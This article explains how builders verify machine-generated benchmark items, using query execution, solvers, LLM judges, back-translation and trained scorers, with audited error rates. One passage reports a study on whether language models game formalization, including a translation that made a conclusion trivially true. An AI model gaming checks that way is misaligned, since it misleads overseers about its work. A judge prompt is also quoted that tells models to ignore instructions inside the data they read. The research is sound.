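The program first picks about 15 entities at random from those directly linked to the seed, including the Nobel Peace Prize, Norway and Alfred Nobel, and collects the triples that connect them to it. GPT-4.1 reads these triples and decides whether they are enough for a good question. The question must require at least two linked facts, have a clear answer and be too obscure to answer from general knowledge.

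The triples around the Nobel Prize are not enough, so GPT-4.1 names entities to explore further. Its instructions favour specific people, events and awards over broad entries such as countries, so it should choose Alfred Nobel or the Nobel Peace Prize over Norway. The program then adds 10 to 15 random neighbours of each chosen entity:

Gₜ₊₁ = Gₜ ∪ T(Cₜ)

Here Gₜ is the set of triples after *t* rounds, Cₜ the set of entities chosen for exploration, and T(Cₜ) the sampled triples around them. Sampling keeps the set small enough for a model to read, because a well-connected entity can have thousands of other entities within a few steps.

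In the example, the new triples lead from the Nobel Peace Prize to Schleyer, and from him to the International Volapük Academy and his birthplace, Oberlauda. GPT-4.1 now has enough. In a single response it writes a question, a set of answers, the triples that support them and a SPARQL query. As Zhang and colleagues show it, the finished question asks which Peace Prize nominee founded the academy and was born in Oberlauda. Compared with the two-line query for Schleyer given earlier, this one needs a further condition:

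```
?x wdt:P19 wd:Q885402 .
```

P19 is "place of birth" and Q885402 is Oberlauda. Like the condition about the prize, this line can be left out without changing the result. Extra conditions can make a question look harder, but they also give the model more chances to make a mistake that doesn't change the result.

### The acceptance rule and the repair of queries

The program runs the query on Wikidata and compares the result set R with the model's answer set A. According to the main description of the method, it accepts the item if

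R = A

This comparison can reveal incomplete answer keys. GPT-4.1 received only a sample of the triples, so its answer may omit a second person who meets all the conditions. In that case, the query searches the whole graph and returns both people, so the sets differ.

If they differ, a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites the query and the program runs it again. After three failed attempts, the program discards the item. These repairs are often harmless, because a query can fail for reasons unrelated to the answer, such as a syntax error or a wrong identifier.

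But a repair can also hide a real error. The faulty question about which *winner* of the Peace Prize founded the academy has Schleyer as its key, and the query for winners returns nothing. GPT-4o mini is then given the question and the query, told that the query returned no results, and asked to make it return some. It is also instructed to keep only essential conditions and to avoid filters unless they are strictly necessary. It could replace "award received" with "nominated for", or drop the prize altogether. Either change makes the query return Schleyer, even though GPT-4o mini doesn't see the key. The program then accepts the item with its false question, since only the query can change at this stage.

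Zhang and colleagues also describe the acceptance rule in a second, weaker form. In their analysis of the errors that got through, the query's results only have to overlap with the model's answers:

R ∩ A ≠ ∅

The two rules treat overly broad queries very differently. When a query consists only of triples that must all hold, removing one can add results but never take any away. If C′ is what remains of a set of conditions C after some have been dropped, then

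R(C) ⊆ R(C′)

The equality rule fails an item if the query returns any extra result. The overlap rule ignores extra results, so dropping a condition from the query can make a failing item pass but can't make a passing item fail. The repair instructions encourage simpler queries, which also makes a pass more likely.

Two of the accepted errors fit the weaker rule better. One question asks which owner of the Shroud of Turin was a dynastic house and not a person. The answer is the House of Savoy, but the key also lists Geoffroi de Charny, Jeanne de Vergy and "pope". Another asks for the father of Wu Yingxiong who led the Revolt of the Three Feudatories. The answer is Wu Sangui, but the key adds four others, including the Kangxi Emperor and the Qing dynasty, both of which he was rebelling against. These keys look like the results of queries that had lost their narrower conditions, though GPT-4.1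 may have written the extra names itself.

### How many accepted items are wrong

KGQAGen generated 15,451 items and accepted 10,787 (69.8%). Zhang and colleagues audited 300 randomly chosen accepted items, using the same procedure as for the older datasets. They judged 289 (96.3%) correct, compared with an average of 57% for the older datasets and 45% for the model-written Dynamic-KGQA.

A sample of 300 leaves some uncertainty. With *p* = 289/300, *n* = 300 and *z* = 1.96, the usual value for 95% confidence, Wilson's formula for the interval is

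(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

which gives a range from 93.6% to 97.9%. The full set therefore contains roughly 220 to 700 faulty items, with a best estimate of about 400. The interval allows for the luck of the draw but not for mistakes by the annotators, who were checking their own team's dataset. At least one of their explanations is wrong: it describes the House of Savoy as an individual.

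An error rate of 3.7% would put about 40 errors among the 1,079 items set aside for testing models. Among the systems that had to find the relevant facts in Wikidata themselves, the best two scored 60.2% and 59.9%, a gap of about three questions. The error rate is low for a dataset of this kind, but too high to settle which of those two systems is better.

It is also unclear how much of the accuracy comes from running the queries. GPT-4.1 may simply have written good items, and Zhang and colleagues did not audit the 4,664 that the program rejected. If *r* is the share of rejected items that were faulty, the error rate before the check was

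0.698 × 0.037 + 0.302 × *r*

If every rejected item was faulty, the check cut the error rate from about 33% to 3.7%. If half were faulty, it cut the rate from about 18%. If only 3.7% were faulty, the same share as among the accepted items, the check made the dataset smaller without lowering the error rate. Auditing even 100 rejected items would have narrowed this range considerably.

Some of the rejected items were probably fine, because a good question can come with a query that doesn't run. *GGC* (2026) tested its method for correcting SPARQL queries on SciQA, a set of questions about scientific research, and had to leave out 43 of the 513 test items because the published queries would not run in its test environment. A query's failure to run is only weak evidence that the published answer is wrong.

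### What a match proves

Zhang and colleagues trace the 11 faulty items in the audit to four kinds of fault and plan a remedy for each. None of the items was missed because of a malfunction in the query engine.

| Fault | Items | Example | Planned remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question gives away its answer | 2 | A question containing the word "city" has the key "city" | Reject questions that contain their answers |
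| The question or key misstates a relation | 6 | A question asks for an artist, but the key is a painting | Stricter rules for relations and types in queries |
| The key is incomplete | 1 | Only Dirichlet is accepted for a description that fits several mathematicians | Search for all valid answers |
| Wikidata has a wrong type or a missing name | 2 | The key is "Q9397141", an entity without a name | Compare the entry with other versions of the graph |

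In the painting example, the question asks who created a work about the transit of Mercury. The correct answer is the artist, Giacomo Balla, but the answer key lists his painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*. A query that returns the painting matches the key, so rerunning it won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to notice that the question asks for a person.

A match between the query's results and the key can be evidence that the query asks the same thing as the question and that the graph is correct and complete on that point, but it doesn't prove either. If one person answered the question from a reference book and another wrote the query without seeing the answer, a careless query would rarely happen to return exactly that answer. A match is weaker evidence when the key and query are less independent. In KGQAGen, one model writes the question, key and query from the same triples,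 so the key and query can match because they share a misreading.

Most faulty queries also run without an error message. In the SciQA test, *GGC* attributed 56 failures to the model that wrote the queries. Of these, 14 were syntax errors, which would stop a query from running, and 42 were semantic errors. A builder notices a semantic error only if the query's results conflict with something else, such as an answer key obtained in another way.

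Some pipelines give up that comparison to get complete answer keys. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes SynthKGQA, in which a model also writes the question, answer and query together. The program then runs the query to retrieve all the answers. This would add the missing mathematicians to Dirichlet's item if the query was right. But a query that is too broad adds wrong answers to the key, as may have happened with the owners of the Shroud. SynthKGQA also has another model reword the question to sound more natural, and running the query can't show whether the new wording means the same thing.

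### Correct calculations with outdated data

*DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses structure-first generation for questions that require both research and arithmetic. Its generator, DrBencher, takes figures from Wikidata and specialised databases and puts them into formulas. For example, it divides the population of the Chilean city of Los Ángeles by the city's area to get the population density.

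A language model then writes clues that describe the entity without naming it. It draws one fact from each of several chains of triples, and at least three facts must pass a check that the triple exists and that Wikipedia supports the fact. The model combines these facts with the calculation, so the answerer must identify the city from the clues, look up its population and area, and divide.

Before accepting a question, the program runs the formula again and discards the question if the result has changed. The result should always be the same, because both runs use the same code and stored figures. This confirms that the calculation is reproducible, but it can't detect a wrong population figure, which gives the same wrong density both times.

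Seven annotators with experience in evaluating question-answering systems reviewed all 354 questions that remained after automatic filtering, and one of the researchers made the final decisions. They found 268 valid, or 76%. The other 86 had these faults:

| Main fault | Items | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or incorrect data | 30 | 35% |
| Ambiguous description, or one that fits several entities | 24 | 28% |
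| Invented or overstated fact | 19 | 22% |
| Wrong entity | 9 | 10% |
| Fact about a related entity attached to the wrong one | 4 | 5% |

Of the 30 data errors, 22 were in questions about finance, where companies report new figures every quarter. Lee and colleagues give a validity rate of 84% without stale data, but they count the 30 items as valid. Excluding those items gives 83%. Either way, about one question in six had some other fault, even though code computed the answer key.

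Most of those other faults were in the wording. Wikidata has a relation, "found in taxon", for compounds that researchers have detected in an organism. The model turned this into "produced by", although an organism can contain a compound without making it. In another case, Wikidata places the Nufenen Pass in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps. The model left out the Lepontine Alps and wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. The formula can still give the right number for the pass, but the question describes a place that doesn't exist.

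The 76% is not directly comparable with KGQAGen's 96% because DrBencher also discards questions its own model can answer, from memory or with a browser and other tools. If the answer key is out of date, a model that finds the current figure is marked wrong, so DrBencher keeps the question. The filter therefore tends to keep faulty questions, and the error rate may have been lower before filtering.

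The annotators also often disagreed. On the 159 items used to measure agreement, two annotators gave the same verdict 76% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.30. Few disagreements were about outdated data, which a reviewer can look up. Most were about whether a question was ambiguous or a fact was invented, so the total of 86 errors depends partly on how strict the final reviewer was.

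Storing the query or code with each item makes outdated keys easier to find. Zhang and colleagues suggest rerunning KGQAGen's queries as Wikidata changes, and Lee and colleagues propose recalculating their answers from current data. Any item whose result changes needs a new key or a date in the question, but a change that nobody has entered in the database won't show up in the results.

### Using a solver instead of a database

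For logic puzzles, the facts are in the text, so there is no database to go out of date. The difficulty is translating the text into formulas. ProverGen avoids this by starting with formulas and turning them into sentences. LLMEval-Logic (2026), a Chinese benchmark from a team at Fudan University, starts with the text instead. Its annotators wrote puzzles about ordinary situations, such as roommates' schedules or borrowing from a library, and paired each with a formal translation.

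Z3, a widely used solver, checks the answers to these translations. Given a set of formulas, it looks for values that make all of them true. For premises P and a statement φ, the benchmark uses it in three ways:

- φ is possible if P ∧ φ has a solution.
- φ is necessary if P ∧ ¬φ has no solution, where ¬ means "not".
- To enumerate the possibilities, Z3 lists the solutions of P.

Suppose exactly one of three roommates, Ann, Ben and Cai, cleans the kitchen, and Ann is away. There are two solutions, one in which Ben cleans and one in which Cai does, so it is possible but not necessary that Ben cleans.

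If the translation says "at least one" instead of "exactly one", Z3 still finds that Ben's cleaning is possible but not necessary, so both answers match a correct key. Only listing every solution reveals the mistake, because the list then includes a third solution in which Ben and Cai both clean. A matching list of solutions is therefore better evidence of a correct translation than a matching yes-or-no answer, which many mistranslations can also produce.

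LLMEval therefore adds a handwritten checklist to each puzzle, with yes-or-no statements about whether a translation preserves the logical relations, the stated constraints and the question itself. The benchmark has 246 of these single-question puzzles, and Z3 checked their answers. A group of AI agents wrote 190 harder puzzles by rewriting the easier ones, with separate agents for answering and verification. LLMEval does not describe the answers to the harder puzzles as verified by Z3.

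*HyperLogic* (Ming Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the project, which tests how reliable agreement between two translations is. Students write short puzzles, and AI agents make them longer and harder without solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 then separately translate each finished puzzle into code, and logic solvers, including Z3, compute the answers. A human expert, assisted by an AI agent, checks both translations against the puzzle's text.

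| Expert's finding | Share when the two answers agreed | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Both translations correct | 58.7% | – |
| One translation needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both translations needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| Answers differed only in notation | – | 9.5% |
| The puzzle was ambiguous | 14.3% | 4.2% |

When the answers differed, at least one translation was usually wrong, so disagreement is a good reason to look at an item. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the item is sound. In more than a quarter of the questions on which the answers agreed, both translations needed correction, even though the models came from different companies and worked separately. Some of those corrections may not have changed the answer. The puzzles are also long, with backgrounds averaging about 3,300 Chinese characters even in the easier set, so they leave more room for misreading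 than a question about Schleyer. But KGQAGen's key and query come from a single response by one model, so they are even less independent than these translations.

*HyperLogic* also uses the solver to help reviewers find mistranslations. If the formulas allow a situation that the text rules out, the translation has lost a rule. The program generates situations that the formulas allow, describes each in the puzzle's own vocabulary and has a separate checker look for a sentence in the text that rules it out. In the kitchen puzzle, one such situation would have Ben and Cai both cleaning. Reviewers can see that this contradicts "exactly one" more easily than they can spot the error in a page of formulas.

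To find invented rules, the program removes one formula at a time and looks at the situations that become possible. Suppose the translator had added that Cai never cleans. Removing that formula allows Cai to clean, which the text permits, so the formula doesn't belong.

HyperLogic includes a puzzle only when both reviewed translations give the same answer, but its developers warn that both translations may still misread the puzzle in the same way. The solver can produce the situation in which Ben and Cai both clean, but a person or a language model has to read the puzzle to decide whether the puzzle allows it.

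## Checking meaning with language models

The Peace Prize item is faulty because its question is about a *winner* but its query is for a nominee. It can still pass a symbolic check, but anyone who compares the question with the query can see that they differ. In a semantic check, a language model makes this comparison.

Much of the evidence on these checks comes from *formalization*, which means translating mathematics or logic puzzles into a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. Comparing a Lean statement with a textbook formula is much like comparing a SPARQL query with a question.

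### A direct verdict

The simplest check is to show a model both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a typical prompt, which gives two judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, a mathematical problem in plain language and its Lean version. The prompt lists what to look for, including missing or added assumptions, changed numbers or units, and a change in what the problem asks for. It tells the judges to accept equivalent reformulations, and to treat the problem and the code as data so that they don't follow any instructions these contain.

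The output can also be a set of scores. In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 rate formal versions of proofs from Euclid's *Elements* from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the formal version includes every step of the original and makes the same assumptions. Separate scores indicate which part needs repair, but a builder who wants to use them as a filter must set a minimum score.

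A language model asked directly whether a translation is faithful often misses small changes that look plausible. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated 303 logic puzzles into Lean and tried to prove the conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged whether suspicious translations were faithful. One puzzle mentions "a design by Max", meaning one that Max created, but DeepSeek-R1 translated the relation as "Adores", so the formula was about designs that Max likes. The judge missed this error, although its instructions listed wrong relations among the errors to look for.

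In another puzzle, a premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 used the same formula for both, so the conclusion followed trivially. The judge missed this as well. Comparing the result with the answer key wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because the model's answer, "true", was correct.

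Kim and colleagues reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts themselves. They found six missed errors and also some false alarms, in which the judge objected to a logically equivalent formula. For example, "not (A or B)" means the same as "not A and not B". The judge's miss rate is the share of faulty translations that it failed to catch, so it depends on how many of the 50 translations were faulty. If 12 were faulty, the judge missed half of them, and if 30 were, it missed a fifth.

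### Naming the error before scoring

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *ErrEval* that LLM judges overrate bad questions partly because they go straight to an overall score. In their method, a small classifier first reads a passage, a question about it and the expected answer, and chooses from 11 labels. Ten are kinds of error, such as a vague question, a false fact or a question that doesn't fit the answer, and the last is "no error". The method then adds the relevant labels and their definitions to the prompt of an LLM judge, which scores the question.

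To train the classifier, Fu and colleagues first used language models to write questions with particular errors. They kept a question only if at least two of three other models identified the intended error with high confidence. Later rounds added questions from ordinary question generators, and people checked some of the cases where the classifier's predictions were uncertain. The final classifier chose exactly the right set of labels for 75.7% of the questions in a development set, compared with 38.6% for GPT-4o using only a prompt.

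Fu and colleagues tested the method on QGEval, a collection of generated questions that people have rated on seven criteria. The correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings rose by a relative 13%, averaged over four judges. The weakest judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, gained the most, from 0.238 to 0.320, while GPT-4o rose only from 0.331 to 0.346. All four judges are older models, and current ones may gain even less.

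A pilot with 300 questions suggests that finding the error is harder than scoring the question once the error is known. Llama 3's correlation with the human ratings was 0.293 without labels, 0.462 with the classifier's labels and 0.504 with labels from people.

For a filter, the share of bad questions that get a high score matters more. Without the labels, Llama 3 gave the top score for fit between question and answer to 93.5% of the questions that people had rated poorly on that criterion. With the labels, the figure was 81.3%, so keeping only questions with the top score would still let through about four in five of the bad ones. The labels may also fail to affect the score, since they are only extra text in the judge's prompt.

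### Back-translation

A judge model given both versions at once may detect a difference but treat it as unimportant. Back-translation splits the task between two models. The first rewords the formal version without access to the original, and the second compares that rewording with the original.

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, use back-translation together with a direct verdict. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work from the US standards institute NIST, into Lean. One entry is the formula

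Γ(*s*)Γ(1 − *s*) = π/sin(π*s*)

which holds for every complex number *s* that is not an integer. The first model receives the Lean statement and the definitions it uses, but without the programmers' comments. Those comments describe the formula in words, and a model that read them might repeat the description instead of translating the code. It returns a sentence in English with lists of the variables, constraints and symbols. If the Lean version had left out the condition on *s*, the sentence would begin "For any complex number", and the second model could see that something was missing.

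The second model also receives a list of conditions from earlier in the source, because a formula in a reference work often depends on a sentence several pages earlier. It classifies the translation as faithful, divergent or uncertain. Mei and Douglas require a verdict of "faithful" from both the direct check and the back-translation.

Back-translation can also catch the faulty Peace Prize item. The query translates back into a question about a nominee who founded the academy, while the original question asks about a winner. If the query is missing its condition about the prize, the new question doesn't mention the prize.

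The method can fail in the first step if the model turns an odd statement into the sensible one it resembles. Plain language can also be too ambiguous to show an error. "Everyone read a book" fits both a formula in which each person read some book and one in which they all read the same book.

Even a perfect back-translation can hide a logical fault. Mei and Douglas describe an entry about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions that physicists use to describe how light bends around edges. The second model judged the back-translation faithful, but a later review of the proof found that two of the Lean version's assumptions contradicted each other. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was provable but applied to nothing. To find such a fault, a checker has to work out what the assumptions imply together, not just compare sentences.

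### Entailment and pass rates

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. An entailment check takes two statements and returns yes or no for whether the first entails the second. Two statements mean the same only if each entails the other, so a check in one direction can miss an error. In the kitchen puzzle, "exactly one roommate cleans" entails "at least one roommate cleans", but not the reverse. Checking only whether the puzzle's text entails the formula would therefore accept the mistranslation.

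*Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses an entailment check for CAME-Bench, a test of how well AI agents remember long conversations. A program plans each conversation as a series of symbolic operations, such as the assistant proposing a certain hotel for the first day, and a language model then writes the dialogue. GPT-4.1 mini checked 200 randomly chosen pairs of an operation and its wording, half from travel planning and half from debates, and 99.5% passed.

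This pass rate doesn't measure the judge's accuracy, since a judge that approved everything would score 100%. GPT-4.1 mini had also written the travel dialogue, so for half of the pairs it was checking its own work. Yang and colleagues separately had people read four conversations and answer the benchmark's questions, and the people agreed with 98.25% of the stored answers. This is better evidence that the answer keys for those four conversations are correct, but it doesn't measure the judge's error rate.

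Three quantities determine what a judge's figures mean. Let *e* be the share of faulty items among those it checks, *t* the share of sound items that it accepts, and *f* the share of faulty items that it accepts. Then

pass rate = (1 − *e*)*t* + *ef*

agreement with people = (1 − *e*)*t* + *e*(1 − *f*)

accepted-error rate = *ef* / ((1 − *e*)*t* + *ef*)

These formulas treat the human verdicts as correct. A builder mostly wants to know the accepted-error rate, and neither of the other two figures is enough to calculate it.

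*ToolLoop* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that writes training examples for models that use software tools. Each example contains a user's request and the matching function calls. The language model Qwen-Max checks the meaning at every stage, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on 94% of a random sample of 100 instances. How impressive that is depends on how many of the instances were faulty. If half were, 94% would be an impressive result, but if only six were, a judge that accepted everything would have agreed just as often.

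The sample is also small. By Wilson's formula, the true agreement rate could be from about 87% to 97%. The estimate of *f* is even less certain, because it depends only on the faulty items in the sample. A judge that misses a quarter of faulty items has about a 6% chance of catching ten in a row. Builders can plant errors in sound items to test the judge on more faulty ones, but planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.

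A check of 100 items can therefore show that a judge isn't badly broken, but not that its accepted-error rate is 1% rather than 5%. Zeng and colleagues call theirs a sanity check. It also showed that Qwen-Max sometimes accepted a number with a fractional part where the function required a whole number, and sometimes accepted the name of a geographic location where the function required a city. A few lines of code can catch the first mistake, but catching the second requires knowledge of the place.

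### A trained scorer

A builder can also train a small model for this one comparison. In *Q-NL Verifier*, Schwabe, Siebel and colleagues (2025) trained a model that takes a SPARQL query and a question and returns a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means they match.

The training data came from about 6,000 Wikidata queries in LC-QuAD 2.0, whose questions crowdworkers had written. GPT-4o wrote a new question for each query as an example of a match. Its prompt contained readable names in place of Wikidata's ID numbers, and short descriptions of the entities and relations. For examples of a mismatch, Schwabe and colleagues asked for a question with very similar wording but a clearly different meaning. Questions taken from other queries would have been too easy, because the scorer could have rejected them by comparing names.

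They tried two designs, a *bi-encoder*, which turns the query and the question into separate vectors and measures how similar they are, and a *cross-encoder*, which processes both texts together. With 0.5 as the threshold for a match, the cross-encoder agreed with human judgments 85% of the time on average, and the bi-encoder 82%.

The human judgments covered 300 queries, each with questions from five sources. The table gives the cross-encoder's results. The last two columns describe a filter that removes questions scoring below 0.6.

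| Source of the questions | Correct | Scorer agrees with people | Kept by the filter | Correct among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 60% | 66% | 43% | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 61% | 82% | 52% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88% | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| o1-mini | 94% | 92% | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 93% | 93% | 98% |

The filter is most useful for Llama 3's questions, where it cuts the error rate from 39% to 9% but removes nearly half of the questions. It does little for GPT-4o's questions. Accepting all of them would match people's judgments 97% of the time, more often than the scorer does. The filter removes about 20 of the 300 questions, most of which were correct.

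The scorer has the most trouble with the crowdworkers' questions. At the 0.5 threshold, it rejected 42% of the correct ones, perhaps because their wording differs from GPT-4o's. Unfamiliar wording also causes problems in other questions. For example, the scorer gave 0.04 to a correct question that replaced the query's entity name, "figure of the Earth", with a phrase about mathematical descriptions of the Earth's shape.

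Schwabe and colleagues found that the scorer often gave high scores to questions that were wrong because the model had misread a Wikidata record. Wikidata can store a marriage as a record of its own, with the spouse's name and an end date. One query was for the date when the singer Alla Pugacheva's marriage to Mykolas Orbakas ended. Gemini misread the record and wrote a question about when her *spouse's* relationship with Orbakas had ended. The researchers suggest adding descriptions of entities and relations to the scorer's input.

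Averages over many questions are more reliable than single scores. The scorer's average ranked the five sources in the same order as the human judgments did, although it was too low for the crowdworkers, at 0.43 when 60% of their questions were correct. The scorer can help a builder choose between generators even when it is too unreliable for deciding whether to keep a single question.

### Several judges with the same blind spots

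A builder can give the same item to several judges and accept it only if enough of them agree. *ErrEval*, for example, requires two out of three to agree. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two judges accepts a faulty item with probability *f*, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes on faulty items. The probability that both accept a faulty item is

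*f*² + ρ*f*(1 − *f*)

If each judge accepts 20% of faulty items (*f* = 20%) and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of faulty items get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.5, 12% do. If the judges always make the same mistakes, 20% still get through, and the second judge adds expense without catching any more. Requiring both judges to accept an item also loses sound items, since two independent judges that each accept 90% of sound items will both accept only 81%.

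*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that even models from different companies share mistakes. One reason is that they learn from much of the same text. The problem is worse when a model judges an item it wrote, because it will probably repeat any misreading. It can also miss an ambiguity in the question, because its first reading is the same one it used when writing the question.

The writer and the judge can also make the same mistake because they receive the same information. One query in LC-QuAD 2.0 looks for a body of water that has the Los Angeles River as a tributary. GPT-4o reversed the relation and wrote a question about which body of water is a tributary of the Los Angeles River. Schwabe and colleagues attribute some such reversals to Wikidata's descriptions of relations, which can be too brief to make the direction clear. A judge from another company may make the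 same mistake if it receives the same description.

A trained scorer can also learn mistakes from its training examples. Schwabe and colleagues used GPT-4o's questions as examples of correct ones. If about 3% of them were wrong, as in the sample of 300, the scorer learned to accept those errors. Going by the published rates, it accepted roughly one in eight of Llama 3's wrong questions but about six of GPT-4o's nine wrong ones. Nine questions is a very small sample, and GPT-4o's errors were also subtler, so training explains at most part of the difference.

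A judge from a different model family should share fewer mistakes with the writer. The choice of model also matters. In Mei and Douglas's tests, GPT-5.5 accepted fewer faulty statements than Claude Opus 4.6. Giving the judges different information can also help. In back-translation, the first model isn't given the original wording, so that wording can't influence how it interprets the formula.

### Grading answers is a separate task

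Language models also compare meanings when they grade replies, and the prompt may look similar. Misgrading a reply changes only one model's score, while accepting a faulty item affects every model that takes the test.

Exact matching rejects correct replies that are worded differently from the key, such as "Australian dollar" for "AUD". Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second step for KGQAGen-10k, the dataset that KGQAGen produced. If a reply fails the exact match, GPT-4o mini decides whether it means the same as the key.

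These results from 2025 illustrate the effect of the grading rule and say little about what current models can do:

| System | Exact match | With equivalent wordings accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 6.9% | 12.3% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.4% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o, given the relevant facts | 82.5% | 84.9% |

When a language model judged the same answers by meaning instead of exact matching, GPT-4.1's score rose by nearly ten points. The same change raised GPT-4o's score by only 2.4 points when its prompt included the relevant triples, perhaps because it could copy the names from them. The two LLaMA models swapped places in the ranking. A comparison under exact matching therefore partly measures how closely each system's wording resembles the answer key's.

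The second step can raise a score but not lower it, because GPT-4o mini checks only the replies that did not match in the first step. Some of the increase may come from wrong replies that it accepted. People would have to check a sample of the newly accepted replies to estimate how many were wrong.

Accepting equivalent wordings also doesn't correct a wrong key. In the KGQAGen item whose key is a painting instead of the painter, the correct reply is "Giacomo Balla". A grader that follows its instructions will mark that reply wrong because it doesn't mean the same as the key. A reply that gives the painting's title passes the exact match, so GPT-4o mini doesn't grade it.

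## What combining symbolic and semantic checks catches

A query engine and a language model each catch errors that the other misses, so using both lets fewer faulty items through than either check alone, though some errors still get past both.

| Error | Found by running the logical form? | Found by comparing meanings? | Another test that helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | Yes | Sometimes | – |
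| Wrong computed answer | Yes, if the logical form is right | Rarely | Solving the question by a different method |
| Incomplete set of answers | Yes, if the whole set must match and the data is complete | Rarely | Searching a second source |
| Question and query ask different things | Only if the result differs from the key | Usually | Trying the query on invented examples |
| Ambiguous wording | No | Sometimes | Listing every possible reading |
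| Outdated source | No | Only if the model knows the newer fact | Rerunning the query on current data |
| Contradictory premises | Only if the program looks for them | Sometimes | Asking a solver whether all the premises can be true |

Ambiguous wording and outdated sources, such as a graph that still lists Ollanta Humala as president of Peru, can get past both checks.

### Four checks on formal mathematics

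Mei and Douglas measured how well four checks work together on mathematical statements in Lean. They added two mechanical checks to their direct verdict from GPT-5.5 and their back-translation, and a statement must pass all four.

In the numerical check, a program picks values for the variables, calculates both sides of a formula and flags the statement if the results differ. This quickly exposes a wrong sign, but it can easily overlook a missing condition. For example, the entry Γ(*s*)Γ(1 − *s*) = π/sin(π*s*) breaks down only when *s* is an integer, and the program may never pick one. The check also can't handle definitions, limits or infinite sums.

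The vacuity check looks for statements that are provable but empty. It runs Lean's simplest proof commands, which shouldn't be able to prove a substantial theorem. If a finished proof exists, the check also replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder. If the proof still works, it didn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

Mei and Douglas used three sets of labeled statements. The library set contains 182 correct and 289 incorrect statements from their own translation project, including 160 errors they planted. ProofNet contains undergraduate problems (163 correct, 204 incorrect), and Beyond Compilation contains graduate-level problems (245 correct, 106 incorrect). LeanScorer, an earlier method they included for comparison, has a language model judge each part of a statement separately.

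| Set | Method | Incorrect / accepted | Accepted-error rate | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library set | All four checks | 5 / 105 | 4.8% | 45.1% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 28 / 178 | 15.7% | 17.6% |
| | LeanScorer | 10 / 93 | 10.8% | 54.4% |
| Beyond Compilation | All four checks | 3 / 154 | 1.9% | 38.4% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 10 / 227 | 4.4% | 11.4% |
| | LeanScorer | 7 / 175 | 4.0% | 31.4% |
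| ProofNet | All four checks | 14 / 153 | 9.2% | 14.7% |
| | GPT-5.5 alone | 26 / 176 | 14.8% | 8.0% |
| | LeanScorer | 17 / 135 | 12.6% | 27.6% |

The combination had the lowest accepted-error rate on every set, but it rejected many more correct statements than GPT-5.5 alone did. On the library set, it caught 23 more errors than GPT-5.5 and rejected 50 more correct statements.

The library set also gives the combination an advantage, because the numerical or vacuity check originally found 76 of the 100 incorrect statements that come from the project's log of corrections. The combination flagged 179 of the 184 planted errors, older mistakes and misprints, and GPT-5.5 alone flagged 176. The other 20 of the combination's 23 extra catches were among the remaining 105 incorrect statements, nearly all of which come from that log.

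The false alarms included 52 of 99 correct theorems that had already passed the project's own semantic check. The combination also flagged all seven statements in which Mei and Douglas had corrected a misprint in the source. Copying the misprints would have made these statements false, but the corrected versions no longer matched the source, so a judge that compares the two could flag them.

More than half of the statements in the library set are wrong, far more than a good generator would produce. If only 10% were wrong and each method still accepted the same shares of correct and incorrect statements, the accepted-error rate would be about 0.3% for the combination and 1.3% for GPT-5.5 alone. For a builder who already has a good generator, the lower rate may not justify rejecting so many correct statements.

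### Which checks did the work

Mei and Douglas did not test the combination with individual checks removed. The combination also makes between five and six model calls per statement, while the single judge makes one, so part of the combination's advantage could come from the extra calls. The closest they come to an ablation is counting the errors that each kind of check found. This count includes RLM25, a collection of 621 statements from research projects that has no labels for correctness.

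| Errors found | By the semantic checks | By all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation, labelled incorrect | 101 | 102 |
| Beyond Compilation, labelled correct but defective | 27 | 61 |
| ProofNet, labelled incorrect | 183 | 186 |
| ProofNet, labelled correct but defective | 2 | 2 |
| RLM25, defective | 205 | 205 |

These counts differ slightly from the main results, which imply that the combination caught 103 of the items labelled incorrect in Beyond Compilation and 190 in ProofNet. By either count, the semantic checks found nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 alone caught 96 and 178 respectively, so most of the improvement on labelled errors came from adding back-translation, at least on Beyond Compilation.

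The mechanical checks were most useful for finding errors that the labels had missed. The labels in Beyond Compilation come from another language model, GPT-5.2, which had rated many defective statements as correct. The numerical check flagged 41 of these "correct" statements, and experts found defects in all 41. Experts confirmed only 35 false alarms on this set, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 38% to about 19% of the statements not known to be defective.

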